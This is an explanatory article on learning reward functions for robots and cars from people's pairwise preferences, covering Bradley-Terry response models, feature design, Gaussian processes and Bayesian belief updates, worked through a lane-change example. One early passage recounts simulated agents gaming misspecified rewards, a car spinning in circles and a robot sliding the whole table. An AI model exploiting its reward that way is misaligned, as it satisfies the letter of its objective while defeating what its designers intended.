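# Learning Reward Functions from Human Preferences for Dynamical Systems, and How Many Queries It Takes

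## What is learned, and why people are asked to compare

Preference-based reward learning gives a robot, car or other controlled machine its goal by asking a person to compare pairs of possible motions and say which is better. From the answers, a program infers a rule that scores every motion the machine could make, and the machine then carries out a motion that scores highly. Roboticists use the method when nobody can write a good scoring rule by hand, and when people want different things from the same machine, as passengers do when a car changes lanes. The method combines physics from control engineering with inference from the statistics of paired comparisons, a subject about a century old.

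### The system, its motions and their scores

The machines are dynamical systems, which have a state (the numbers that describe the system at one moment) and receive a control (the input at that moment). The state and control together determine the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states. When chance plays no role, engineers write x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state, u is the control and f is the dynamics.

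A car comes up behind a slower truck and has to move one lane to the left. It starts 30 metres behind the truck and gains on it by 5 metres every second. The centre of the next lane is 3.5 metres away. Three numbers are enough to describe the state: how far the car has moved sideways, how fast it is moving sideways, and the gap to the truck. The control is the sideways acceleration, which the car's computer can change every half second. If the computer starts with 0.56 metres per second squared, then half a second later the car has moved 7 centimetres to the left, is moving left at 0.28 metres per second, and is 27.5 metres behind the truck.

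Applying f repeatedly produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and controls over a fixed time, here six seconds. The system is deterministic, so the starting state and the controls determine the whole trajectory. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), a paper on robots that learn from comparisons, also represents a trajectory by its starting state and controls. In our first example, trajectory A, the car changes lanes in five seconds. It pushes left at 0.56 for the first half of that time and right at 0.56 for the second, and it finishes with a gap of 5 metres. In trajectory B, the car changes lanes in three seconds, pushing at 1.56 in the same pattern, and finishes with a gap of 15 metres.

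A reward function gives each trajectory a number, higher when the person likes the trajectory more. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses the most common form, R = w · φ, where φ is a list of features, or measured properties of the trajectory, and w is a list of weights that set how much each feature counts. Let smoothness be 1 minus half the sideways acceleration, and let clearance be the final gap divided by 20 metres. Trajectory A then has smoothness 0.72 and clearance 0.25, and trajectory B has 0.22 and 0.75. For a passenger whose weights are 0.6 on smoothness and 0.8 on clearance, A is worth 0.63 and B is worth 0.73, so this passenger prefers B, the brisk lane change.

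Once a machine has a reward function, a program called a planner can search over sequences of controls, use f to predict where each one leads, and keep the sequence with the highest reward. If every lane change has the same shape as A and B, only its duration T is left to choose, and the reward is highest where T cubed equals 56 times the smoothness weight divided by the clearance weight. For this passenger, that gives a lane change of about 3.5 seconds, which leaves 12.6 metres of gap. If the two weights were swapped, the lane change would take 4.2 seconds and leave 9 metres. Where the dynamics are unknown or too complicated to search, researchers often train a policy instead, which is a rule that maps each state to a control. They do this by having a simulated machine try different controls and reinforcing those that lead to more reward.

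### Why the reward is hard to write by hand

A designer could set the weights by hand, but would have to decide how much clearance a smoother ride is worth. Both features are needed. Without smoothness, the planner shortens the lane change until the tyres lose their grip. Without clearance, it stretches the lane change over the full six seconds, so that the car reaches the truck's bumper just as it finishes. The passenger's weights of 0.6 and 0.8 mean that avoiding one extra metre per second squared of sideways acceleration is worth 7.5 metres of gap. With the weights swapped, it is worth 13.3 metres. Hardly anyone could say which figure matches their own preference, but most people could say which of two lane changes they would rather sit through.

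Real mistakes tend to be cruder than a wrong exchange rate. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) describes a simulated car that was rewarded for high speed on a highway and learned to spin rapidly in circles, and a simulated robot that was supposed to slide a block across a table but slid the whole table. In practice, the designer writes a plausible reward function, watches what happens, adjusts it and tries again. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes this informal trial and error as a significant bottleneck for applying reinforcement learning to real problems.

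### Demonstrations, scores and comparisons

The obvious alternative is to have the person demonstrate the task. Inverse reinforcement learning then looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behavior would be a good choice. Every moment of a demonstration carries some information about what the person cares about, but demonstrations are hard to give. A robot arm may have seven joints and its handheld controller fewer inputs, so the motion a person produces is often not the one they intended. People also do not want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively as they do, a finding that Palan and colleagues cite against learning from demonstrations alone.

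People also demonstrate some things better than others. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a knife through a cluttered kitchen. The person cares about bystanders but can't attend to everything at once, so they steer well clear of the hot stove and fail to keep the blade consistently away from people. Merker and colleagues also measured effort with a standard workload questionnaire. Twelve people who answered comparison questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, while twelve others who guided a robot arm by hand rated it at 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for guiding the arm, but that difference could easily be chance in groups this small, and most of it disappeared when the researchers left out physical demand. This evidence suggests that comparisons take less physical effort,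 but it is less clear whether they take less mental effort.

Biyik and colleagues hold that people cannot reliably give a trajectory a numerical score. A passenger who gives the first lane change 7 out of 10, for example, has no fixed idea of what a 7 is. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, claim only that comparisons were easier to give than scores "in some domains".

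Some evidence favors ratings over comparisons. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), people sorted single motions into a few classes such as "bad", "ok" and "good", and found this less demanding and less frustrating than comparing pairs. A rating can also carry more information than a comparison, up to two bits with four classes and about three and a half with twelve. But people may not use the classes consistently. When Kharyal and colleagues let eight participants choose their own scales, the number of classes ranged from 4 to 12, and people often gave different ratings to motions that the benchmark's own reward scored about the same. The researchers interpret these differences as preferences that the benchmark misses, but they might equally be noise, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which. Still, the reward functions learned from these ratings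 trained simulated robots well, and the participants reported little effort. The case for comparisons is therefore stronger against demonstrations than against coarse ratings.

Comparing requires much less of a person. A query is one question put to a person, usually "which of these two trajectories do you prefer?" Biyik and colleagues start both trajectories from the same state, so that the person judges the driving and not the situation. Some researchers offer more than two options, or allow the answer "equally good". The person only has to recognise the better motion, so comparisons work even for a machine whose body is so unlike a human's that nobody could demonstrate anything with it. The answer is also about what the person sees the machine do, so it bears directly on how they want the machine to behave.

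Each comparison gives little information. A question with two possible answers yields at most one bit, and it yields a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. When the passenger picks lane change B over A, the answer shows that clearance counts for more than smoothness, but not by how much. It also does not show that B is any good, since a person who dislikes both motions has no way of saying so. Palan and colleagues say that comparisons are more accurate than demonstrations but less informative. Their system uses demonstrations to find the rough region of plausible rewards and comparisons to search within it.

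In a study reported in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users gave feedback for 21 minutes with each of two tools, one for comparing pairs of motions and one for comparing whole groups at once. Participants rated the pairwise tool easier to use, but the groupwise tool produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions.

### Where the idea comes from

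The statistical methods are much older than their use in robotics. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a method for paired comparisons in 1927, and in 1928 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed a model for rating chess players from their games. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and it now carries their names, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each item i a positive strength π(i), and the probability that i beats j is π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)). In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the same rule from an axiom about how people choose, which also covers choices among more than two options. Bradley's survey *Paired Comparisons* lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the main applications.

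Computer scientists later studied the problem as preference learning. One branch, label ranking, trains a program to predict how a fixed set of labels should be ordered for each new case. By 2012, several groups were applying comparisons to the behaviour of simulated machines. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) set out to learn "a human's preferences for how a dynamical system should act", which has remained the field's aim. They built on label ranking, but their users compared continuous trajectories that had to obey a car's dynamics, on roads with other moving agents. Their program also generated the questions itself.

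Developers of large language models use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two written answers, and a neural network learns to predict their choices, often using the response model from 1952. The network's predictions become the reward for further training.

### The loop, and what makes it hard

For a dynamical system the whole job runs as follows.

1. The designer chooses the form of the reward function. For the lane change that means two features and two unknown weights.
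2. The designer chooses a response model, which states the probability of each answer for any given weights. It is needed because people do not always pick the trajectory with the higher reward.
3. The program holds a belief, a probability distribution over the possible weights, and after each answer it shifts the belief towards weights that make that answer likely.
4. The program picks the next query, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.
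5. Questioning ends, because the belief is narrow enough or because the person has had enough.
6. The planner runs on the learned reward, and someone checks whether the person likes what the machine now does.

Step 4 leaves the most room for choice. The program can draw its questions at random, which is called passive querying, or choose each question based on earlier answers, which is called active querying. Sadigh and colleagues chose active querying because the learned reward depends strongly on which trajectories and situations the person sees.

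Three things limit the loop. Each answer gives at most one bit. The unknown is continuous, so no finite number of answers determines it exactly. The person answering also gets tired and makes mistakes. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis to judge how an assistive robot should move around them. Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 answers. The participants gave about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes, roughly 44 seconds per answer, whereas a questionnaire on the same settings took them a little over four minutes. This is a hard case, because the participants had severe impairments and the design asked about every pair instead of selecting which to ask about. But answers are scarce in general, and *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes frequent queries as a significant bottleneck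 in experiments on physical robots.

Mistakes are harder to plan for because, as White and colleagues point out, people are slower and less accurate when two motions are of similar quality. Suppose the program has learned that the passenger values clearance more than smoothness and must now estimate how much more. A sensible next question would offer a three-second lane change against a four-second one, which tests whether the passenger weights clearance more than about 1.36 times as heavily as smoothness. This passenger's true ratio is 1.33, so the two lane changes are worth nearly the same to them (0.733 and 0.738), and their answer will be close to random.

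## Choosing what the reward function can express

The designer first chooses which reward functions the program may consider, and no number of answers can lead it to one outside that set. Most studies of robots and cars use the linear form R = w · φ, a weighted sum of measured features. This form has only one unknown weight per feature, and the result is easy to read. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) adds that, with a linear reward, each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a flat boundary, and standard methods can search the rest.

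A linear reward function fixes the exchange rate between features. A passenger who would accept one more metre per second squared of sideways acceleration in return for 7.5 more metres of gap must therefore make the same trade whether the truck is 2 metres ahead or 15. A linear reward function also gives equal rewards to any two trajectories with equal features, even if they feel very different to the passenger.

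### The lane change in numbers

From here on, the lane-change example adds 0.18 to smoothness and 0.05 to clearance, which gives rounder numbers and keeps both features between 0 and 1 for every lane change lasting 2.5 to 6 seconds. Trajectory A, the gentle five-second lane change, now has features (0.9, 0.3), and trajectory B, the brisk three-second one, has (0.4, 0.8). With weights of 0.6 on smoothness and 0.8 on clearance, the passenger's reward is 0.78 for A and 0.88 for B. Both rewards are 0.15 higher than before, so the passenger still prefers B by 0.10.

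Now suppose the weights are unknown, except that we assume neither is negative, since few people want a rougher ride or a smaller gap for its own sake. The weight vector then points somewhere in the quarter circle between the smoothness and clearance axes. A real program would cover every angle, but three are enough for arithmetic by hand. We use 15, 45 and 75 degrees from the smoothness axis, the middles of three equal slices.

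| Angle | Weights (smoothness, clearance) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Best lane change | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.97, 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 5.9 s | 0.3 m |
| 45° | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.8 s | 10.9 m |
| 75° | 0.26, 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 2.5 s | 17.7 m |

The passenger's true weights lie at 53 degrees, nearest to the 45-degree candidate.

The 15-degree row shows the problem with a fixed exchange rate between features. With those weights, the car finishes its lane change a third of a metre behind the truck, because the last metre of gap counts exactly as much as the fifteenth. Hardly anyone who likes a gentle ride wants that. The designer can fix this while keeping the reward linear in the weights by redefining clearance as 1 − exp(−gap/5), which climbs steeply over the first few metres and then flattens. The same 15-degree weights then give a lane change of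 5.1 seconds that leaves a gap of 4.6 metres. Roboticists often put the nonlinearity in the features in this way.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

No comparison could have detected that both rewards rose by 0.15, because an answer depends on the difference between two rewards, and a constant added to every reward cancels out.

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) also requires both trajectories in a query to start from the same state, since anyone would prefer a motion that begins at rest on its target to one that begins far away. Any part of the reward that depends only on the starting state therefore cancels out too, which does no harm because the planner cannot change where it starts.

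The answers don't reveal the scale of the weights either. Let ψ be the difference between the features of two trajectories. As Biyik and colleagues point out, the sign of w · ψ determines which one the person prefers, and doubling every weight doesn't change the sign. The scale remains unknown even when people make mistakes. Response models assume that people choose more reliably when the difference in reward is larger, and they multiply that difference by a rationality coefficient, β, which is higher for people who make fewer mistakes. In the most common model, the passenger picks B over A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(B) − R(A)))). With the 75-degree weights, B is worth 0.354 more than A, so if β is 5, the probability is 0.85. Doubling both weights and halving β leaves the probability at 0.85, so the answers can't distinguish a passenger with strong preferences who answers erratically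 from one with mild preferences who answers carefully.

The usual remedy is to fix β and require that the weight vector have a norm (its length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of at most 1. A vector shorter than 1 then represents someone who chooses more randomly. If a person's answers never contradict each other, lengthening the vector always makes those answers more probable, so without the limit the best-fitting weights would grow forever. Other limits have the same effect. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) keeps each weight between −1 and 1. Shi and Knox, who assume answers without mistakes, keep only the direction of the weights, which leaves n − 1 unknowns for n features. The lane change has two weights and therefore one unknown, the angle.

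### Quadratic costs from control engineering

Control engineers usually write a goal as a cost to minimize. The standard cost sums x′Qx + u′Ru over the trajectory, where x is the state measured from its target, u is the control, and the matrices Q and R set how heavily to penalize deviation from the target and use of the controls. (R here is a matrix, not the reward.) Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, calls controlling a linear system under such a cost perhaps the simplest and best-studied problem in optimal control.

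The cost looks unlike a weighted sum of features because it squares things, but the squares fall on the states and controls and the unknowns stay linear. With two state variables,

x′Qx = Q₁₁x₁² + 2Q₁₂x₁x₂ + Q₂₂x₂².

Each term is an unknown entry of Q or R times a number we can compute from the trajectory. Summing the terms over time and negating the total, because the person wants a low cost, gives w · φ again. For example, the entry of R for sideways acceleration multiplies the sum of the squared accelerations over the half-second steps of the lane change, which is about 3 for trajectory A and 15 for trajectory B.

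So methods for linear rewards can learn a quadratic cost. With n state variables and m controls, the symmetric matrices Q and R have n(n+1)/2 and m(m+1)/2 distinct entries. The hidden scale removes one, which leaves n(n+1)/2 + m(m+1)/2 − 1 free parameters. For the lane change, with three state variables and one control, that is 6, compared with one for the two hand-picked features. Avoiding the choice of features in this way therefore means learning more parameters, and their number grows with the square of the number of state variables. Q and R must also never give a negative cost, or the planner could keep improving its score by driving away from the target.

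In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) tried this on a simulated system of three masses joined by springs, with six state variables and two forces, which gives 23 free parameters. They used model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans a short way ahead, applies the first control, and then plans again from the new state. A simulated judge always preferred the trajectory with the lower cost under a hidden Q and R. To limit the free scaling, they required the first diagonal entry of the learned Q to be at least 1.

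After 1,000 random pairs, the learned cost predicted 99.8% of the judge's answers on 500 test pairs, and the controller that used it had a true cost only 1.3% higher than that of a controller using the hidden matrices. With 20 pairs, the figures were 92% and 36%. The prediction percentages make the method look slightly better than it is, because matrices drawn at random already predicted 83% of the answers, and for each dataset the researchers trained 20 versions and kept the one that did best on the test pairs.

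The learned matrices often looked nothing like the hidden Q and R. The hidden matrices were diagonal, while the learned ones had large off-diagonal entries. This is probably because the positions and speeds of connected masses move together, so quite different matrices rank the system's possible motions in nearly the same order. The mismatch hardly matters if the goal is a good controller, but it matters a lot for anyone who wants to infer from the weights what the person cares about, or to reuse them on a machine that moves differently.

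### Where features come from

Shi and Knox propose a procedure for non-experts. The designer lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters until only basic objectives are left. For example, "drive safely" and "drive smoothly" become fewer collisions and less discomfort. The designer then finds something measurable for each, such as peak acceleration or the rate at which acceleration changes. If a machine could score well on a measure while missing its purpose, the designer adds other measures so that the machine can satisfy them all only by doing what the person wants.

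This usually gives too many features, so the last step removes duplicates. The designer draws a diagram of which measurements cause which others. A measurement counts as covered if it is in the reward or if everything that directly causes it is covered, and an algorithm finds the minimum-cost set that covers every measurement. Shi and Knox prove that the algorithm works, but their paper covers only process and theory, so nobody yet knows whether non-experts would end up with good features.

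The lane change suggests a problem with the last step. Its duration determines both the sideways acceleration and the gap, so if duration is easy to measure, the algorithm will pick it and drop the other two features. But a linear reward with duration as its only feature is highest at one end of the range, either 2.5 or 6 seconds. No weight makes 3.5 seconds best, even though duration determines everything the passenger cares about.

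### Gaussian processes and learned features

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) shows the same problem in a game of mini-golf. A robot arm hit a ball towards eight targets, and each person privately gave the targets different scores. The robot wasn't given the scores or the target locations, and it could vary only the speed and angle of the shot. A reward that is linear in speed and angle can favour hard shots to the left, but it can't favour a moderate shot at a target in the middle. A linear reward would work only if someone designed more features, such as the distance to each target.

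A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions, can replace the weighted sum. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the rewards of two trajectories should agree given the distance between their features. Each answer raises or lowers the reward around the two trajectories the person saw, with less effect further away. The reward can peak anywhere, so a Gaussian process over duration alone could put the best lane change at 3.5 seconds. Adding a constant to the reward function doesn't change any answer, so the reward at one arbitrary point is set to zero.

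Ten people each answered 50 questions. The program chose 15 to train a Gaussian process and 15 to train a linear reward, another 15 were random and trained a second Gaussian process, and the other 5 tested all three models. The Gaussian process with chosen questions predicted 74% of the test answers, and each of the other two models predicted 62%. People then watched the best shot according to each model and rated it from 1 to 9. The ratings averaged 6.9 for the Gaussian process with chosen questions, 5.1 for the one with random questions, and 3.4 for the linear reward. The ratings are better evidence than the percentages because each person answered only five test questions. The researchers also picked a task on which the linear reward was bound to fail, so we can't tell from either result how often real tasks are like this. In their driving simulation, where a computer answered in place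 of a person, the linear model learned faster whenever the true reward was linear, although the Gaussian process eventually caught up.

Using a Gaussian process takes more computation. After N answers, the program works with a table of 2N rows and 2N columns, one for each trajectory shown. The exact belief after an answer is no longer a Gaussian process, so the program has to approximate it. The calculation also becomes heavy when there are many features, so the researchers assume only a few, which someone still has to choose.

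*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) keeps the weighted sum of features but uses a program to generate one of them. The work was motivated by an odd result from the 2017 driving study by Sadigh and colleagues, in which participants ended up with similar reward functions whose best trajectories were almost indistinguishable. People may agree about driving, or the features may have been too crude to show how they differ.

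Katz and colleagues started with four hand-made features similar to those in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), which covered staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the road and avoiding the other car. They then added the output of a small neural network that took in the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from the other car. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions that the program chose and then 75 standard test questions. The learned feature improved predictions of the test answers by between 2% and 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose answers the four hand-made features already predicted best. Adding more learned features brought no significant further gain.

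With the hand-made features alone, the best trajectories were again nearly identical for everyone except one driver, who had often chosen to go backwards. With the learned feature, they varied from driver to driver. This variation is weak evidence of different preferences, because the network had about 600 parameters fitted to only 70 answers, and networks that flexible can differ by chance. The better predictions on questions left out of training more strongly suggest that people want different things from a car and that the hand-made features did not capture this.

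The learned feature was still limited by its inputs. For one driver, it gave the same value whether the car was ahead of the other vehicle or behind it, because the network received only the distance between them. After the researchers added an input that indicated whether the cars were drawing apart, the feature reflected this driver's preference for being in front. A designer who learns a feature no longer has to write its formula, but still has to choose the network's inputs. A neural reward model replaces the whole weighted sum with a network, but usually requires many more answers.

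### Features that matter more in some situations

A linear reward also assumes that each feature has the same weight in every situation. On a wet road, most passengers would want a larger gap for the same smoothness. A program that treats the wet road as a new task would have to learn both weights again, although the passenger still cares about the same things.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, separate what a person values from how much each feature counts in a given situation. For each feature, they train a small network that takes the feature and the full state and returns an adjusted value between 0 and 1. For example, the adjusted distance to a stove should rise with the actual distance when the stove is hot, but hardly vary when it is off. The reward weights then apply to the adjusted features. To train these networks, the researchers show a person two situations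 and ask in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove, or whether the two are equal.

In simulations of a robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil, the method needed a tenth as many ordinary preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. With only 5 to 10 such questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. These counts exclude the 100 special questions asked beforehand for each feature that depends on the situation. The alternatives received the same number of questions in advance, so the comparison is fair, but the method mainly helps people who will teach the robot several tasks, rather than someone with one task and only ten minutes.

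Twelve people then taught the method how a utensil's sharpness and a stove's heat should affect the robot's distance from a person and from the stove. They preferred the adjusted features to the originals after as few as 25 questions per feature, and their ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 questions. They rated pictures of what the program had learned and did not watch a robot act on it. Their preferences varied a good deal; for distance from a person, six wanted roughly the same thing, and the other six described five different versions.

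### Comparing controllers without a reward

*Preference-based MPC calibration* (Zhu, Bemporad and Piga, 2020) has a person compare whole controllers instead of learning a reward function. A model predictive controller has many settings, such as how far ahead it plans, how often it replans, and how strongly it avoids sudden changes. The program tries one combination, and the person watches the result and says whether it beats the best so far. The program then chooses the next combination using a smooth function fitted to the person's answers, with a bonus for combinations unlike any it has tried.

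In simulation, Zhu tuned three settings of a chemical reactor's controller and five settings of a car that overtakes slower traffic, using 50 experiments and 49 comparisons for each system. For the reactor, the researchers also wrote a scoring formula and let a program optimise it over another 50 experiments. The two controllers performed about equally well, but writing the formula took several rounds of trial and error. For the car, they never found a formula that worked. Zhu was the only judge in both cases, so the results show that the method suits an expert who knows what to look for, but not how well it would work for ordinary passengers.

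The approach saves a lot of work because nobody has to choose features or specify how reward depends on them, and it produces a controller that already runs. The person can also consider things that are not in the trajectory. Zhu, for example, gave top priority to whether the car's computer finished each plan before it had to start the next.

That priority is also a reason the result may not transfer. The best settings for the car had it replan every 0.085 seconds, the shortest interval the researchers allowed. In the worst case, a plan took 0.0808 seconds to compute on a 1.8 GHz laptop, which left a margin of 5%. On a slower processor, the car would miss the 0.085-second deadline with the same settings, and Zhu would have to start the comparisons again.

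A change in traffic causes a similar problem. Suppose the program had compared lane changes of different durations directly and settled on 3.5 seconds for the passenger. If the car now gains on the truck at 10 metres per second instead of 5, it reaches the truck after 3 seconds, half a second before it has finished changing lanes. With the learned weights, the planner can compute a new lane change of 2.8 seconds without any more queries. A real model predictive controller reacts to traffic and would cope better than a fixed duration, but its settings would still be tuned for the old conditions. This is a good reason to learn a reward function even when tuning the controller directly would take fewer answers.

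### Answers that no weights explain

If the features leave out something the person cares about, the answers will eventually contradict each other. Suppose the passenger picks trajectory B, the brisk lane change, on an empty road. On another day a motorcyclist is close by in the next lane, and the passenger picks trajectory A, the gentle one. The features don't include the motorcyclist, so they are (0.9, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8) both times. The first answer requires clearance to outweigh smoothness, and the second requires the opposite. The weights that best fit both answers give A and B the same reward, as if the passenger had no preference between them, even though the passenger had a clear preference each time.

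A program that allows for mistakes will count these contradictions as careless answers. Zhu and colleagues, whose method tolerates some contradictions, say that the fitted function may be too inflexible or the judge may be inconsistent. One way to tell which explanation is right is to ask the same question again. A careless person will sometimes change their answer, while a passenger who cares about the motorcyclist will give the same one every time.

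In Krupa and colleagues' second experiment, a missing feature limited accuracy even though the simulated judge made no mistakes. The judge preferred whichever trajectory settled sooner, which no quadratic cost can express exactly. The learned cost reached about 95% accuracy, and going from 400 pairs to 1,000 did not improve it. It also failed to reproduce some of the answers it had learned from, whereas in the first experiment, with a quadratic judge, it reproduced 98% to 100% of its training answers. With real people, a missing feature is harder to detect because mistakes also lower accuracy. Katz and colleagues found that their learned feature tended to help most for the drivers whose answers the hand-made features had predicted worst, so at least some of those unexplained answers were real preferences rather than mistakes.

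Shi and Knox's method gives no such warning. Each question splits the remaining weights, so some weights fit whichever answer the passenger gives, and the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that a mistaken answer permanently removes the true weights and a missing feature goes unnoticed. Their questions are made-up combinations of feature values, such as 0.9 for smoothness and 0.3 for clearance, so the passenger compares numbers and doesn't see a motorcyclist to react to.

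## From answers to a belief about the reward

Suppose the program shows the passenger both lane changes and the passenger picks A, the gentle one. With their true weights of 0.6 on smoothness and 0.8 on clearance, B is worth 0.10 more, so the answer is a mistake. The program can't detect the mistake, so it has to shift its belief towards weights that favor smoothness, but not so far that later answers can't correct it. The response model determines the size of the shift.

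### The response model

Nearly all the work on robots and cars uses the formula from the previous section, which is the Bradley-Terry model with exp(βR) in place of an item's strength. If ψ is the features of A minus the features of B, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·ψ)).

A has 0.5 more smoothness and 0.5 less clearance than B, so ψ is (0.5, −0.5), and w·ψ is A's reward minus B's.

If the rationality coefficient β is 0, the person picks at random and the answers carry no information. If β is extremely large, the person always picks the trajectory with the higher reward, and each answer eliminates every weight vector inconsistent with it. For values in between, the person makes more mistakes when the two trajectories have similar rewards. With β at 5, our passenger picks B 62% of the time, compared with 85% for someone with the 75-degree weights. With β at 20, the figures are 88% and 99.9%.

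One argument for this formula comes from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that the probability distribution that assumes nothing further is the exponential one above, and that β falls as the average shortfall grows. Our passenger makes a mistake worth 0.10 on 38% of attempts at this question, an average shortfall of 0.038. The formula is therefore a sensible default when we know little about a person, but experiments have to establish whether people actually choose this way.

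### Updating the belief by hand

By Bayes' rule, the new belief in each weight vector is proportional to the old belief times the probability of the answer under those weights. We start with the three candidates from the previous section, a belief of one third in each, and β = 5.

| Candidate | w·ψ | P(A) | One third × P(A) | Belief after answer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.354 | 0.854 | 0.285 | 0.57 |
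| 45° | 0 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.33 |
| 75° | −0.354 | 0.146 | 0.049 | 0.10 |

The products in the fourth column add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. The passenger's mistake has made the 15-degree candidate the most probable, although their true weights lie at 53 degrees. The probability of the 75-degree candidate has fallen to 0.1, but the candidate has not been ruled out.

Now the program repeats the question, and the passenger picks B. The probabilities of this answer are 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854. Multiplying them by the current belief gives 0.083, 0.167 and 0.083, and dividing by their sum, 0.333, gives a belief of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25.

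Contradictory answers are evidence of near-indifference, so they don't return the belief to one third each. A person with 15-degree or 75-degree weights has a clear preference and would give this pair of answers only 12% of the time, while someone who finds A and B equally good would do so 25% of the time. The 15-degree and 75-degree weights remain equally likely.

Opposite answers to the same question would cancel completely if people made mistakes equally often on easy and hard questions. *Active Preference-based Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) uses an update closer to that idea. It raises the belief in possible preferences that agree with the answer and lowers the belief in those that don't. If the belief in each group is multiplied by one fixed factor, opposite answers leave it unchanged, and the program learns nothing from the person's wavering.

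Random mistakes matter less as answers accumulate. If the passenger answers the same question ten times and picks B six times, the belief becomes 0.004, 0.84 and 0.15. The order of the answers doesn't matter, because the program only multiplies probabilities.

### Sampling many possible weights

Three candidates are enough for one unknown angle, but the list grows too long as weights are added. With six weights and ten possible values for each, it would have a million entries. Most programs instead draw a sample of weight vectors in proportion to the belief, using the Metropolis algorithm. It starts at some weight vector and proposes a small random change. If the belief is higher at the new vector, it moves there. If the belief is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new belief to the old, and otherwise stays put. After answer A, for example, it always accepts a move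 from 45 to 15 degrees, but accepts a move from 45 to 75 degrees 29% of the time, because 0.146 divided by 0.5 is 0.29. Over many steps, the algorithm visits each region in proportion to the belief there. Because it needs only ratios, it doesn't have to add up the belief over all possible weights.

Biyik and colleagues use an adaptive version, which adjusts its proposals as it runs. Citing speed, they also replace the logistic formula with a simpler one, min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), where I is 1 if the person picked A and −1 if they picked B. They describe the replacement as log-concave with a peak value that is always 1. The logarithm of a log-concave function never curves upwards. Multiplying such functions together can't create a second separate peak, so the sampler can't get stuck on a minor one. The logistic formula is log-concave too, but the replacement also has a flat top, since all weights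 that agree with an answer get exactly the same value.

This simplification can change the belief noticeably. With β = 5 inside the exponential, answer A gives the three candidates values of 1, 1 and 0.17, which normalize to a belief of 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08. Answer A therefore no longer distinguishes a person who strongly prefers A from one who is indifferent. After the contradictory answer B, the belief in the 45-degree candidate is 0.75, compared with 0.50 under the logistic formula.

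According to Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, the linear model is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. A program can therefore avoid sampling by finding the best-fitting weights with standard software and approximating the belief with a Gaussian (bell curve) around them. However, when Merker and colleagues replaced the belief learned from simulated demonstrations with a Gaussian, their robot arm did worse.

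A Gaussian is easy to edit, however, so they could improve the starting belief. They kept what the demonstrations had taught about features the person had attended to, made the belief flat for relevant features the person had neglected, and pushed the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. In simulation, the edited belief led to 13% more reward than the unedited one after five comparisons and 11% more after ten. But when the program wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it threw away good information and started out worse.

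### Letting people say "about equal"

A person who sees no difference between two lane changes must guess if the only options are A and B. *Asking Easy Questions* adds an "about equal" option and a number δ for the smallest difference a person can perceive. With β included, the formulas are

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − β w·ψ)),

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + β w·ψ)),

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B).

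When δ is 0, the third probability is 0 and the model reduces to the original one. When δ is 1 and β is 5, the probability of "about equal" is 0.26 for the 15-degree and 75-degree candidates and 0.46 for the 45-degree one. If the passenger gives that answer first, the belief in the 15-, 45- and 75-degree candidates becomes 0.26, 0.47 and 0.26. This single answer is almost as informative as the two contradictory answers were.

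In simulations of four tasks, the "about equal" option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. Discarding the "about equal" answers slowed learning in three of the tasks, so part of the gain came from those answers. The option still helped when each simulated person had a different δ, between 0 and 2, that the program had to learn along with the weights. But the simulated people followed these same formulas, and the experiments with real participants offered only two answers, so it is less clear how much the option helps real people.

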